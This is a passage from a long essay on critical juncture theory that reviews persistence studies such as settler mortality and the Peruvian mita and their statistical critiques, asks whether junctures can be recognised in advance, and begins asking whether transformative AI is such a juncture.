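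The cases have less in common than the label "critical juncture" implies. Atlantic trade and industry both created opportunities for people outside the ruling group, and earlier institutions affected whether those people could take them. Coffee exports could grow without outsiders taking up such opportunities. Guatemala became a successful exporter with forced labor, so its institutions affected who profited from coffee but did not prevent the country from exporting it. The boom then made those institutions harsher. How well these results apply to another shock therefore depends partly on whether a small elite could exploit it alone.

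The size of the earlier difference also varies. The Netherlands and the most absolutist monarchies were two points apart on a seven-point scale, slavery distinguished the plantation colonies from the settler ones, and foreign armies created much of the difference within Germany. These are fairly good examples of institutions whose economic effects appeared late, but not of trivial differences that became decisive. Nor are Costa Rica and Guatemala, which were already very different in 1821.

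Bisin and Moro argue in *Late for History* that the effects in studies of this kind are likely to vary from case to case. Cantoni and Yuchtman, addressing the general worry about such results, argue that their dependence on circumstances can make them more useful, because knowing why an effect appeared tells us where else to expect it. This is right in principle, but it requires knowing the cause. If French law made the Rhineland grow, a similar reform might help another country that is about to industrialize, but the reform might do very little there if the Rhineland grew because of coal.

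Even if we correctly explain why a reform worked in one place, the same rules may not work elsewhere. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024) ask whether good institutions look the same everywhere or have to fit local customs and beliefs. Closing the guilds helped newcomers in German towns where guilds had kept them out. In a country without guilds, reformers would first have to find out who was keeping newcomers out, and how.

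## Do old institutions really explain present differences between countries?

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, institutions that colonial powers set up centuries ago help explain why Chile is richer than Nigeria today. Persistence studies try to test such claims by linking a present outcome to a feature of the same place in the distant past. Countries with secure property rights are richer on average, but this doesn't show that secure property made them rich. Rich countries can also afford better courts, and climate or education may influence both wealth and institutions. The experts who score institutions may also give higher scores to countries they know are rich. Researchers have tried to get around these problems by finding an outside influence on institutions, or by comparing places on either side of an old border.

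### Settler mortality as an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a popular school fills its places by lottery. Winners are 60 percentage points more likely than losers to attend, and later earn 600 dollars a year more on average. Only attendance can explain the difference in earnings, so attending must be worth 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 dollars a year.

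In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) used the death rates of Europeans in the colonies as a substitute for randomly assigning institutions. Where Europeans died in large numbers, few settled, and colonial powers mostly built states to extract wealth. Where the climate was healthy, settlers came and demanded elections, jury trials and secure property. They argue that both kinds of institutions outlasted colonial rule. Europeans knew the risks. The Sierra Leone Company lost 72 percent of its European settlers in its first year, 1792 to 1793. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it thought too many would die there, and Britain sent the convicts to Australia instead.

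The study covers 64 former colonies. It measures present institutions by how well each country protected investors against expropriation between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its estimates imply that doubling the death rate goes with a score 0.423 points lower and with income about a third lower, or 0.397 on a logarithmic scale. As with the lottery, dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of institutions on income:

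0.397 / 0.423 ≈ 0.94

Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8. With Chile's institutions, Nigeria's income would in the long run be higher by a factor of

e^(0.94 × 2.2) ≈ 7.9

Chile was in fact about 12.5 times as rich. A direct comparison of scores and incomes, without the instrument, gives an effect of 0.52 and predicts a ratio of only about 3. Acemoglu and colleagues think the direct comparison understates the effect because the score is a crude measure of institutions. But the instrument would overstate the effect if colonies that were deadly to settlers are poor today for reasons other than their institutions.

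Disease itself is the most obvious alternative explanation for why countries where more European settlers died are poorer today. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argues that malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans but had much less effect on local adults, who had acquired immunity. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, while British troops there died at rates between 70 and 170. This is a fair answer for adults, but malaria still killed many local children.

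The evidence for the middle steps of the argument is weaker. Limits on rulers in 1900 account for about 20 percent of the variation in today's property-rights scores, compared with 27 percent for settler mortality and about 30 percent for the share of Europeans in the population in 1900. If mortality and settlement mattered only because they shaped early institutions, we would expect early institutions to be the best predictor of the three. Poor measurement may explain why they are not, since the study gives every country that was still a colony in 1900 the lowest possible score for limits on rulers. Another possible explanation is that settlers brought other advantages with them.

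### The dispute over the death rates

Albouy's (2012) comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* challenged the article's mortality data. Only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 rates from other countries, usually on the grounds that the diseases were similar.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. The rates for seven countries came from three French military campaigns in western Mali. Mali's rate was 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, based on a yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of an expedition in two months. Niger's rate was 400, and the rate for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda was 280. For 16 Latin American countries, the rates came from the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers fighting in Mexico. Hong Kong's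 rate of 14.9 came from a force near Beijing, although British soldiers in Hong Kong had died at a rate of 285 in the 1840s.

The data also mix soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse water, food and shelter and died of disease far more often. The United States and Canada have barracks rates of about 15, while many countries that are now poor have campaign rates. Albouy argues that this makes poor countries look deadlier than they were, which biases the results toward the theory.

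When Albouy kept only the 28 countries with their own mortality rates and controlled for whether those rates came from soldiers on campaign, soldiers in barracks or forced laborers, the link between mortality and property rights weakened from −0.61 to −0.35. The standard error was 0.22, so he could no longer rule out a link of zero. This makes the estimated effect of institutions unreliable, because it is calculated by dividing mortality's effect on income by its link with property rights. An income effect of −0.36 divided by −0.35 gives about 1, but divided by −0.05 it gives about 7. Once Albouy added controls such as latitude, the range of plausible answers usually included every number, positive and negative.

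Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011). They accept that some of the highest mortality rates are too high, and cap every rate at 250 per 1,000, a nineteenth-century British estimate for West Africa, then considered the unhealthiest region in the world for Europeans. The link between mortality and property rights then strengthens, to −0.94 with a standard error of 0.18. They object that Albouy discarded almost 60 percent of the sample, and that his weaker results depend largely on one country, Gambia. With the cap, or without Gambia, the link holds even among the countries he kept. They also think his distinction between campaigns and other service is unclear and inconsistently applied.

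For Latin America, they tried replacing the data on bishops with data on British sailors at South American naval stations. This lowered the regional rate to about 15, roughly the same as in the United States. The link across the remaining 53 countries was then −0.54, but estimates of the effect of institutions on income became very imprecise with some sets of controls.

Albouy considers the cap arbitrary because it removes much of the variation within Africa, but that variation is the least trustworthy part of the data. The capped data are good evidence that colonies that were much deadlier for Europeans tend to have less secure property today. But even perfectly accurate death rates wouldn't help justify the assumption that mortality affects income only through institutions.

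### Across the boundary of the mita

Melissa Dell's 2010 study of Peru examined the mita, a Spanish forced labor system. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities just outside the mita's boundary were exempt, so Dell could compare the two sides without an instrumental variable.

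Soil, climate and culture usually change gradually from place to place, but the obligation to send men stopped abruptly at a line. Researchers can therefore check whether living standards also change abruptly there. Suppose average household consumption rises gradually from 80 to 90 as one approaches the boundary from inside, then jumps to 110 immediately outside. Many things could cause the gradual rise, but the jump is hard to explain without the boundary. This reasoning fails if officials drew the line along an existing divide, such as the edge of the highlands, so Dell concentrated on a stretch where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides.

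Dell found that household consumption was about 25 percent lower inside the old boundary, almost two centuries after the mita ended. Stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. She traced the gap partly to land ownership. Spain had discouraged large estates inside the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for labor. Outside it, large landowners became established and later had the influence to obtain roads. Districts inside the boundary still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

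The result fits the theory's claim that institutions can have effects long after they disappear, but it fits its categories less well. The more prosperous districts had more large landowners, the group that *Why Nations Fail* usually blames for poverty. Dell argues that a landlord could be better for peasants than an unrestrained colonial state. As in Korea, outsiders imposed the difference, so the comparison provides no evidence about institutional drift.

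### Neighbors are not independent evidence

Both studies face a statistical problem because neighboring places tend to resemble each other. They share weather, soil, trade and often a government. If one district in a valley is poor, the next one probably is too, so a hundred districts may contain much less information than a hundred unrelated places. Standard methods that ignore this make results look far more certain than they are.

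Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this with simulated data. They scattered 250 towns at random over a square and gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". Both varied smoothly across the map, but they were unrelated to each other. Researchers test for a link between two such variables with the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the towns had been independent, the t-statistic would have exceeded 2 in absolute value in about 5 percent of the simulations. It did so in 38 percent, and it exceeded 4 in 8 percent. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

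Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, show that the problem can remain after the usual corrections. They simulated two unrelated variables across 722 local areas of the United States and found a highly significant link between them, even after allowing for similarity among areas in the same state. When similarity extends over long distances, collecting more data does not help, because the test statistics grow with the sample. The same problem arises in time series, where two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly can seem closely connected. Economists address it there by studying changes instead of levels, and Müller and Watson find that a spatial version of this method works well.

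### Which results survive?

Morgan Kelly retested 25 persistence studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half once he allowed for spatial patterns. Conley and Kelly later retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. They first added simple controls for location, such as latitude and world region, and ten of the 30 results were no longer statistically significant, even with the original standard errors.

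They also ran a placebo test, replacing the historical variable with random noise that varied just as smoothly across the map. A sound method should find a significant link to noise about 5 percent of the time. In 21 of the 24 studies where they could run this test, the original method found one more than 10 percent of the time, and in a study of Jesuit missions in South America it did so nearly 60 percent of the time. In a synthetic-outcome test, they replaced the modern outcome with a broad geographic trend plus smooth noise. Fourteen of the 30 original results were no stronger than those such made-up data could easily produce.

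Their full correction fits a flexible surface to the map, so the historical variable is tested only on differences that location does not explain. It then groups the places into a few large regions, usually four, and counts each region as one independent piece of evidence. The table gives p-values for eight of the studies. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if no real link existed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

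| Link tested | Original study | Simple location controls | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Towns in 1500 and present income (reversal of fortune) | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave exports and present income in Africa | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Precolonial states and night-time lights in Africa | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 0.16 |
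| Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spanish Inquisition and present income | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Folk tales that punish tricksters and present trust | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

Of the 24 results, only the last two mentioned remained significant at the usual level. Neither is about the institutions that matter most to Acemoglu and Robinson. The Inquisition result also failed a further check, in which Conley and Kelly estimated the effect separately in each region of Spain and compared the estimates.

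A study that fails these tests can still be right, and Conley and Kelly emphasize that they are not trying to disprove individual studies. With four regions, a t-statistic must exceed about 3.2 to be significant, so the correction will miss many real effects. The mita result is borderline, with a p-value that ranges from 0.06 to 0.19 depending on whether they use five, four or three regions. The retest covers only household consumption, not roads or children's growth.

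Controls for location can also remove a real effect. If colonial rule made most of Africa poorer, comparing African countries mainly with one another will hide much of the damage. The retest of settler mortality used the original 2001 regression. In their reply to Albouy, Acemoglu and colleagues report that the capped death rates still predict property rights after controlling for continent and latitude.

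These defenses are reasonable, but they do not restore the original confidence in persistence studies. The studies were attractive mainly because their results seemed too strong to be accidental, and that is no longer a good argument. In about two thirds of the studies that Conley and Kelly could divide by region, the effect had the opposite sign in at least one region. Historians who think the effects of institutions depend on circumstances would expect some such variation, but so would anyone who thinks the links are noise.

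### Geography, skills and colonial ties

Even a solid link between settler mortality and present income would not show what the settlers changed. Jared Diamond, reviewing *Why Nations Fail* in The New York Review of Books, argued that the book neglects geography. Tropical countries have more parasites and poorer soils. Landlocked countries are at a disadvantage because moving a ton of cargo costs about seven times as much by land as by sea. In the mainland Americas, the five temperate countries are on average about five times as rich as almost all of the 17 tropical countries that lie between them. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and his co-authors have also argued that climate affects income directly.

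Diamond adds that good institutions did not appear at random. Every country in western Europe ended up richer and better governed than any in tropical Africa, and he attributes this partly to Europe's much longer history of farming and organized states. Unlike the argument about soils and parasites, this one is about the origins of institutions. Diamond accepts that institutions matter, but his account of where they came from leaves much less room for small differences and luck.

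Acemoglu and colleagues answer that once they account for institutions, neither distance from the equator nor being in Africa predicts lower income. That result depends on whether their instrument is valid. A better test is to check what a direct effect of geography would predict in particular places. If geography acts directly, controlling malaria or building a railway to the coast should raise incomes even under a bad government, and incomes should not jump at a political border that crosses similar land. Diamond himself calls border comparisons, such as North and South Korea, the strongest evidence for institutions.

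Edward Glaeser and three co-authors proposed in 2004 that settlers mainly brought human capital, meaning education and skills. In their account, poor countries often begin to grow under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later. Income should therefore be more closely related to schooling than to constitutions, and a country that educates its people should prosper before it limits its rulers. The finding by Chanda and colleagues that fortunes persisted for peoples, even where they reversed for places, fits this explanation well. Acemoglu and two colleagues replied in 2014 that where Europeans settled, they also set up institutions that gave many people an education. If so, schooling is one way institutions affect income. The Nobel committee's background paper concluded that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

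Reddy (2025), in *Why Nobelists Fail*, offers a third explanation, which he calls "Kith and Kin". Colonies with many British settlers received favors that others did not, including lower tariffs, land grants and easier access to credit and to jobs abroad. Around the mid-nineteenth century, more than a quarter of the British securities issued in London were for American railroads alone. Few settlers lived where mortality was high, so these ties would produce the same correlation that Acemoglu and colleagues found.

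On this view, settler colonies should have grown fastest while their access to British money and markets was best, and copying their laws would do little for a country without such access. Reddy does not test this statistically. The investment figures don't settle the question either, since investors may have chosen American railroads partly because American courts protected them. But the argument does reveal a gap in the border evidence. South Korea had American aid and an open American market as well as different institutions from the North, so even the clearest natural experiment changed more than one thing.

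### Evidence that does not depend on long-run correlations

In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that institutions explain about three quarters of the differences in income between former colonies. That figure now looks much too precise. The data cannot separate the effect of institutions from the effects of everything else that differs between settler colonies and other colonies, and some of the apparent precision came from treating neighboring countries as independent evidence.

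The evidence that societies diverge after a shock does not depend on these correlations, because the studies of German cities after the plague and of Atlantic ports after 1500 compare places with their own past. The spatial problem can still affect these studies, since neighboring cities tend to grow and decline together. Conley and Kelly warn that a common correction, which treats each place followed over time as independent of its neighbors, is especially unreliable. The margins of error for the German cities may therefore be wider than they seem.

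In the American South, historians can follow the same families, landholdings and voting laws from one decade to the next, so they don't have to infer persistence from a correlation across centuries. This evidence is slower to collect and covers fewer places, but it shows who kept the old order going and how.

The theory of critical junctures requires gaps between countries to last for generations, but not for five hundred years. In the earlier example of countries moving between dictatorship and democracy, a starting difference was still large after one century but had almost vanished after three. If real institutional differences fade at a similar rate, a juncture could affect several generations and leave almost no effect that a modern survey could detect. The theory would then explain why countries grew apart in the nineteenth century better than it explains why some are richer than others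 today.

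## Can a critical juncture be recognised before its results are known?

Historians usually find critical junctures by starting from a large divergence and working backward. One objection is that the theory would fit any history, and so predict nothing, if a juncture is whatever upheaval came before the divergence and the decisive small difference is whatever seems to explain it. Any two countries differ in hundreds of small ways, so someone who already knows which one became rich can always find a difference that seems to have favored it.

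Acemoglu and Robinson are especially open to this objection because they also give luck a role. They can credit limits on rulers when the country with slightly stronger limits comes out ahead, and blame a storm or a lost battle when it falls behind. In a related criticism, *Geography, Institutions and the Roots of Global Inequality* (Vasily Arslanov, 2016) finds a systematic bias in how Acemoglu and Robinson interpret their cases. It opens with the historian Marc Bloch's warning that people who search for origins tend to confuse descent with explanation. Such bias is easier to fall into when a theory doesn't specify in advance which differences should matter.

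One defense of the theory is that history is contingent, so nobody could have picked the winners beforehand. This is reasonable up to a point. Doctors know that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, even though they can't say which smokers will get it. A theory of junctures should likewise name the features that improve a society's odds before anyone looks at the results. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson came close to doing this in their study of Atlantic trade, but they already knew how each country had turned out when they scored the limits on its rulers.

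Some methodologists say it is meaningless to assign odds to a single past event, since it either happened or did not. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, replies that people reason about such odds all the time, as when commanders reviewing a successful mission ask how likely it was to fail.

### A definition that does not start from the result

Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The probability must be higher than in the periods before and after. During this period, economic, cultural and organizational constraints loosen, so leaders have more options and their decisions have larger effects.

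"Short" means short relative to the process the juncture starts. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year. Absolute length matters too, because the longer a period lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to appear. The junctures in Collier and Collier's study of Latin American labor lasted between nine and 23 years, long enough for this to be a worry.

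The definition also requires a named institution, because a crisis can open one institution to change and leave another untouched. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate their approach with Henry Ashby Turner's history of January 1933, the month that ended with Hitler's appointment as German chancellor. Turner argues that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy, but that a military regime was still possible. The army could have kept order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi Party was losing votes. About a dozen men made the important decisions, and Turner concludes from the documents that they were free to decide differently. If he is right, that month was a critical juncture for the kind of dictatorship Germany would have, but not for the survival of its democracy.

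A tipping point can also end in sudden change, but it is not a juncture in this sense. Suppose a government's debt grows every year until lenders refuse to lend more. The collapse is abrupt, but it has been getting more likely for years, and the finance minister in office that month has few options left. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that action on the verge of a tipping point might still prevent it, but they argue that a slowly accumulating cause does not usually create a brief period in which decisions matter far more than before.

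Most controversially, the definition does not require anything to change. It therefore conflicts with the one mentioned at the start, which Collier and Munck (2017) defend in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* and which requires a lasting legacy. On their view, a severe shock may produce no juncture at all. In Collier and Collier's study, even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the changes in labor politics that the book explains.

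Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report continuing disagreement about whether junctures have to be large, contingent and institutional, and whether they have to make societies diverge. The choice of definition largely determines whether a juncture can be recognised before its results are known. If the definition requires a lasting legacy, nobody can be sure until the legacy has lasted. Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, people can in principle recognise that an institution is open to change, but they still have to wait to learn whether the opening was short compared with its effects.

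### Near misses

A near miss is a juncture at which large change was possible but the old order was restored. Leaving out near misses biases the evidence. Suppose ten democracies go through a severe crisis and six collapse. A historian who studies only those six finds a large extremist party in each and concludes that such parties destroy democracies. If the four survivors had equally large extremist parties, the conclusion is wrong. The cause might instead be that conservative leaders agreed to work with the extremists, but the historian can discover this only by studying the survivors too.

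Finland was one of the interwar democracies that survived. The violent, anticommunist Lapua Movement began in 1929 and had many supporters in the Civil Guard, a large volunteer militia. In late February 1932, armed guardsmen broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. The movement's leaders then called out more men and demanded a new government. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative who had won office a year earlier with the movement's support, ordered the rebels home in a radio address. The army stayed loyal, the revolt ended within days, and the authorities banned the movement later that year.

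This episode meets most of Capoccia and Kelemen's conditions. The institution is parliamentary government in Finland, the dangerous period lasted about a week, and democracy outlasted it by many years. A few people's decisions mattered much more than usual, since guardsmen who trusted Svinhufvud might have marched on Helsinki if he had wavered. It is harder to show that he could have acted differently. Capoccia and Kelemen want evidence that leaders had an alternative, considered it and only narrowly rejected it. If Svinhufvud never thought of giving in, his loyalty to the constitution was one of the conditions the rebels faced, and the outcome was less open than it looked.

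Eleven months later in Germany, another conservative president, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed the extremists' leader as chancellor, which suggests what might have happened otherwise. Comparing similar crises is useful because leaders in one country may have made a choice that leaders in another did not. This comparison is loose, though, because the Nazis were the largest party in the German parliament and the Lapua Movement had no such electoral strength. Leaders also learn from earlier crises abroad, so two cases may not be independent.

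Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a rough score for how critical a juncture was:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterward. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The score is higher when the probability rises a lot, when it ends close to 1, and when a short juncture affects a distant outcome.

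Near misses can score highly because P₀ is the lowest probability, which may come in the middle of the crisis. Suppose Finland's chance of being a democracy in 1937 was 95 percent before the revolt, fell to 60 percent during it, and then returned to 95. A comparison of before and after would show no change, but the rise from the lowest point is 35 percentage points. If the juncture lasted a week, the score is about 1.9. If it began with the movement in November 1929, it lasted 28 months and the score is about 0.25. The result depends heavily on when the historian thinks the juncture began, and nobody can measure the probabilities. Capoccia and Kelemen sensibly offer the formula as an aid to clear thinking and do not expect historians to calculate scores.

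### What decides the outcome?

Capoccia and Kelemen emphasize the choices that powerful people make during a juncture. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons put more weight on critical antecedents, which are earlier differences between societies that combine with people's choices to produce different outcomes. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia places Acemoglu and Robinson on the side of antecedents.

The British Reform Act of 1832 is good evidence that politicians' choices matter. According to Thomas Ertman, whose work Capoccia describes, people had been demanding parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century. The demands grew stronger in hard times and weaker in wartime or prosperity, but for decades they did not lead to reform. Ertman attributes the breakthrough to decisions that a few politicians, especially Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, made between 1827 and 1835. Long-standing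 discontent helps explain why reform was an option, but not why it came in 1832.

People's choices can also produce a result that none of them wanted. Stathis Kalyvas found that both the Catholic Church and conservative politicians opposed the creation of Catholic political parties in nineteenth-century Europe, but their responses to anticlerical liberals led to such parties anyway. In France the social conditions seemed right for a Catholic party, but none emerged. A historian could not have predicted where these parties would form from social conditions alone or from leaders' aims alone.

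Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which make societies diverge while the constraints are loose. Something must then reinforce the divergence after the juncture closes. In the Black Death, the loss of population would be a permissive condition, and the strength of towns or village organizations a productive one. The distinction helps explain why some crises pass without much change and why well-organized reformers can fail for decades. It does not settle the dispute over choice, since a productive condition could be either an old institution or a leader's decision.

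These views imply different strategies for someone acting during a juncture. If choice decides the outcome, the most useful strategy is to persuade the few people making the decision before the opportunity passes. If antecedents decide it, much of the useful work had to happen earlier, and a reformer without an organization should probably aim for something that existing groups will defend. Soifer's distinction suggests preparing a proposal and a coalition in advance and waiting for the constraints to loosen. Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia also discusses, would add that people have to win the argument over what kind of crisis they are in. During the economic troubles of the 1970s, for example, business groups persuaded others that fighting inflation was in their interest too, although this was far from obvious.

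Some of this dispute is about degree. In the earlier example of two societies, a push of 0.026 at the moment of the shock was enough to redirect the lower one. A society at 0.3 would have needed a push of 0.2 to reach the dividing line. The same choice by a leader can therefore decide the outcome in one country and make no difference in another. Dunning recommends deciding between choice and antecedents case by case, on the evidence, which seems right.

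### What people can know at the time

In *The World Changed Today!*, Tarrow (2017) recalls telling a colleague on the morning of September 11, 2001 that the world had changed that day. He now thinks nobody can recognize a juncture as it happens, because its effects depend on small, later changes. After the attacks, the use of secret evidence began to spread from national security cases into ordinary criminal justice. Government contractors also benefited from claims of state secrecy, which kept damaging information out of civil lawsuits. Tarrow says he foresaw none of this, and that his remark came more from horror than from analysis.

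His example shows that the content of a juncture's legacy is hard to predict. But someone watching that morning could reasonably have expected American security law to be open to unusual changes, even without knowing which ones would spread.

Waiting does not always settle whether a period was a critical juncture. Kenneth Roberts argues that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were one for Latin American party systems. Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman replied in 2017, more than two decades after many of the reforms, that it was still too early to tell. Junctures often set off reactions and counterreactions, so a scholar can easily mistake one stage of this process for its lasting result.

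Some junctures attract little attention at the time. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, allowed national courts to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that adopted it did not foresee its effects. It gave national judges an ally, litigants a new way to challenge domestic policy, and the Court a steady flow of cases from which to build its authority. Capoccia and Kelemen consider this a critical juncture in the development of a European constitutional order.

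They do not say the same of the Court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, which held that European law gave individuals rights they could use in national courts and that it overrode national law. The Court always had an interest in reaching those conclusions and had plenty of suitable cases, so it might well have reached them later. A contemporary looking for dramatic events would have chosen the rulings over the article.

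Surveys may help detect the more visible openings. *Why Nations Fail* and most other studies examine junctures afterward, but *Spotting Social Change In Real Time* describes a proposal by researchers at Berkeley's Haas business school to study them as they happen, by regularly asking people what they expect from their institutions. If nearly everyone expects elections to decide who governs in five years, the system is probably stable. Growing disagreement may signal a juncture. In Afghanistan, NATO asked 11,500 people every quarter whether the army would defeat the Taliban, and in 2008 only 40 percent thought it would.

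Disagreement is a useful warning of a critical juncture, but it is not enough to identify one. People can be uncertain how a war will end even when no available decision would change the result. The Afghan war also continued until 2021, so uncertainty about it in 2008 was not evidence of a short period in which choices were unusually important. A survey in 1957 would probably have found no disagreement about Article 177, because hardly anyone would have had an opinion on it.

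Such surveys may be most useful for protecting later historians from hindsight. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney define a critical event as one that was causally important and contingent, meaning that it was unexpected given clearly stated expectations. Surveys can record those expectations beforehand, which makes it harder to claim later that an outcome was a great surprise or that everyone saw it coming.

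Someone who correctly recognizes a juncture and its immediate result may still be wrong about the long run, because small chances of leaving a path add up, as in the earlier example of dictatorships and democracies. Dunning, following Stanley Lieberson, notes that a society with an 80 percent chance of staying on its path at each of three independent steps has only about a 50 percent chance of staying on it throughout. Increasing returns could make leaving the path less likely at each successive step, but that needs separate evidence.

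### Signs of a juncture, and evidence against one

Someone living through a possible juncture could look for these signs:

- Well-informed people who recently agreed about which rules would be in force in five years now disagree.
- Groups that could normally block change are divided, discredited or short of money.
- Decision-makers are seriously considering more than one option, as drafts, votes or minutes can show.
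- A small number of identifiable people could settle the matter, and their usual interests do not make their decision obvious.
- A rule under discussion would give several groups a lasting reason to use and defend it, even if few people are paying attention to it.

The last sign would have been the most useful one for Article 177. The first four fit Germany in January 1933 better.

Several findings would count against calling a period a juncture, whether they emerge at the time or later:

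- The people in charge had no workable alternative, or any plausible choice would have led to much the same result.
- The outcome had been growing steadily more likely for years, as at a tipping point.
- The societies were already diverging at the same rate before the supposed juncture.
- A cause that still operates explains the outcome equally well. Collier and Munck give the example of workers in isolated Latin American mines and oilfields, who may have gone on striking because of where they worked, whatever the state had done about unions decades earlier.
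- The institution changed but soon changed back, and nothing suggests that a different decision would have had a more lasting effect.

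## Is transformative AI a critical juncture?

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu tentatively answers yes, writing that AI "can even be interpreted as a critical juncture" because a country's institutions will influence how companies develop and use it, and AI could increase the effects of those institutions. In the same passage, he calls AI a potential continuation of the automation that began with earlier digital technology. These descriptions are in tension, since a trend that was already under way before a supposed juncture is evidence against calling it one.

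### The case for a juncture

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) applies the theory to AI most directly and gives four reasons to expect institutions to diverge. First, AI affects many sectors, each to a different degree, so countries will adapt different institutions. Second, it changes much faster than the law, so old rules govern new problems. Third, access to chips, energy and the internet is very unequal. Fourth, governments disagree about what AI is, whereas in 2020 few doubted that Covid-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialize and appointed the world's first AI minister, while Britain worried about large-scale harm and set up an institute to test models.

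Their best example of an old difference that suddenly mattered is deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered only copyright complaints. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly. Nobody wrote American copyright law with deepfakes in mind, so the case does resemble drift followed by a shock, though on a small scale.

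The argument about speed has become stronger since Nagar and Eaves wrote. They cite an older estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the tasks AI can complete would become about 11 times longer over that period at the older rate and about 100 times longer at the newer one.

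Nagar and Eaves conclude that institutions will diverge more the faster AI develops and the more a few countries dominate it. If AI improved slowly and spread quickly, governments would have time to copy what worked elsewhere, as they did with the internet.

But speed and concentration would cause divergence in different ways. Rapid progress exposes existing differences, as in the theory. Concentration gives countries different shocks, whereas the theory assumes a common one. According to Nagar and Eaves, the United States and China have over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Simon Johnson estimated in *Café Economics* (Edwards 2025) that 95 percent of spending on AI development outside China was in the United States. Countries with such unequal access could diverge even if their laws were very similar.

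Some of the divergence that Nagar and Eaves expect is also between bureaucracies, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson mean divergence in how widely power is shared. Power may be just as widely shared in a country with an institute for testing AI as in a country without one.

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology raises most people's living standards only if they have the power to claim a share of the gains. Medieval watermills and windmills made farming more productive, but most peasants had to work for their lords, who spent much of the proceeds on cathedrals. Henry Ford's electrified assembly lines replaced some workers. But American car production rose from about 30,000 in 1900 to between two and three million a year in the 1920s, and the industry created so many new jobs that workers could form unions and demand higher pay. Wider voting rights, antitrust laws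 and taxes on profits also helped workers share in the gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson have both since applied this argument to AI. Johnson told Edwards he worried that AI could make institutions more extractive, with a few people getting all the income and power. In a September 2026 interview with Valdivieso (2026), *El nobel de economía, Simon Johnson, advierte sobre la IA*, he called for more democratic control over the direction of technology. In February 2026, Acemoglu warned in Fortune (2026) that destroying jobs and increasing inequality would put the United States on a grim path. In July 2026, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argued that AI need not repeat the last 40 years of rising inequality if companies build "pro-worker AI", which helps people do new or more sophisticated work.

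Acemoglu's proposed remedy is mild. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He would start by changing the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This is surprising because his own historical work suggests that elites mostly share gains when other people can force them to.

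### The case for gradual change

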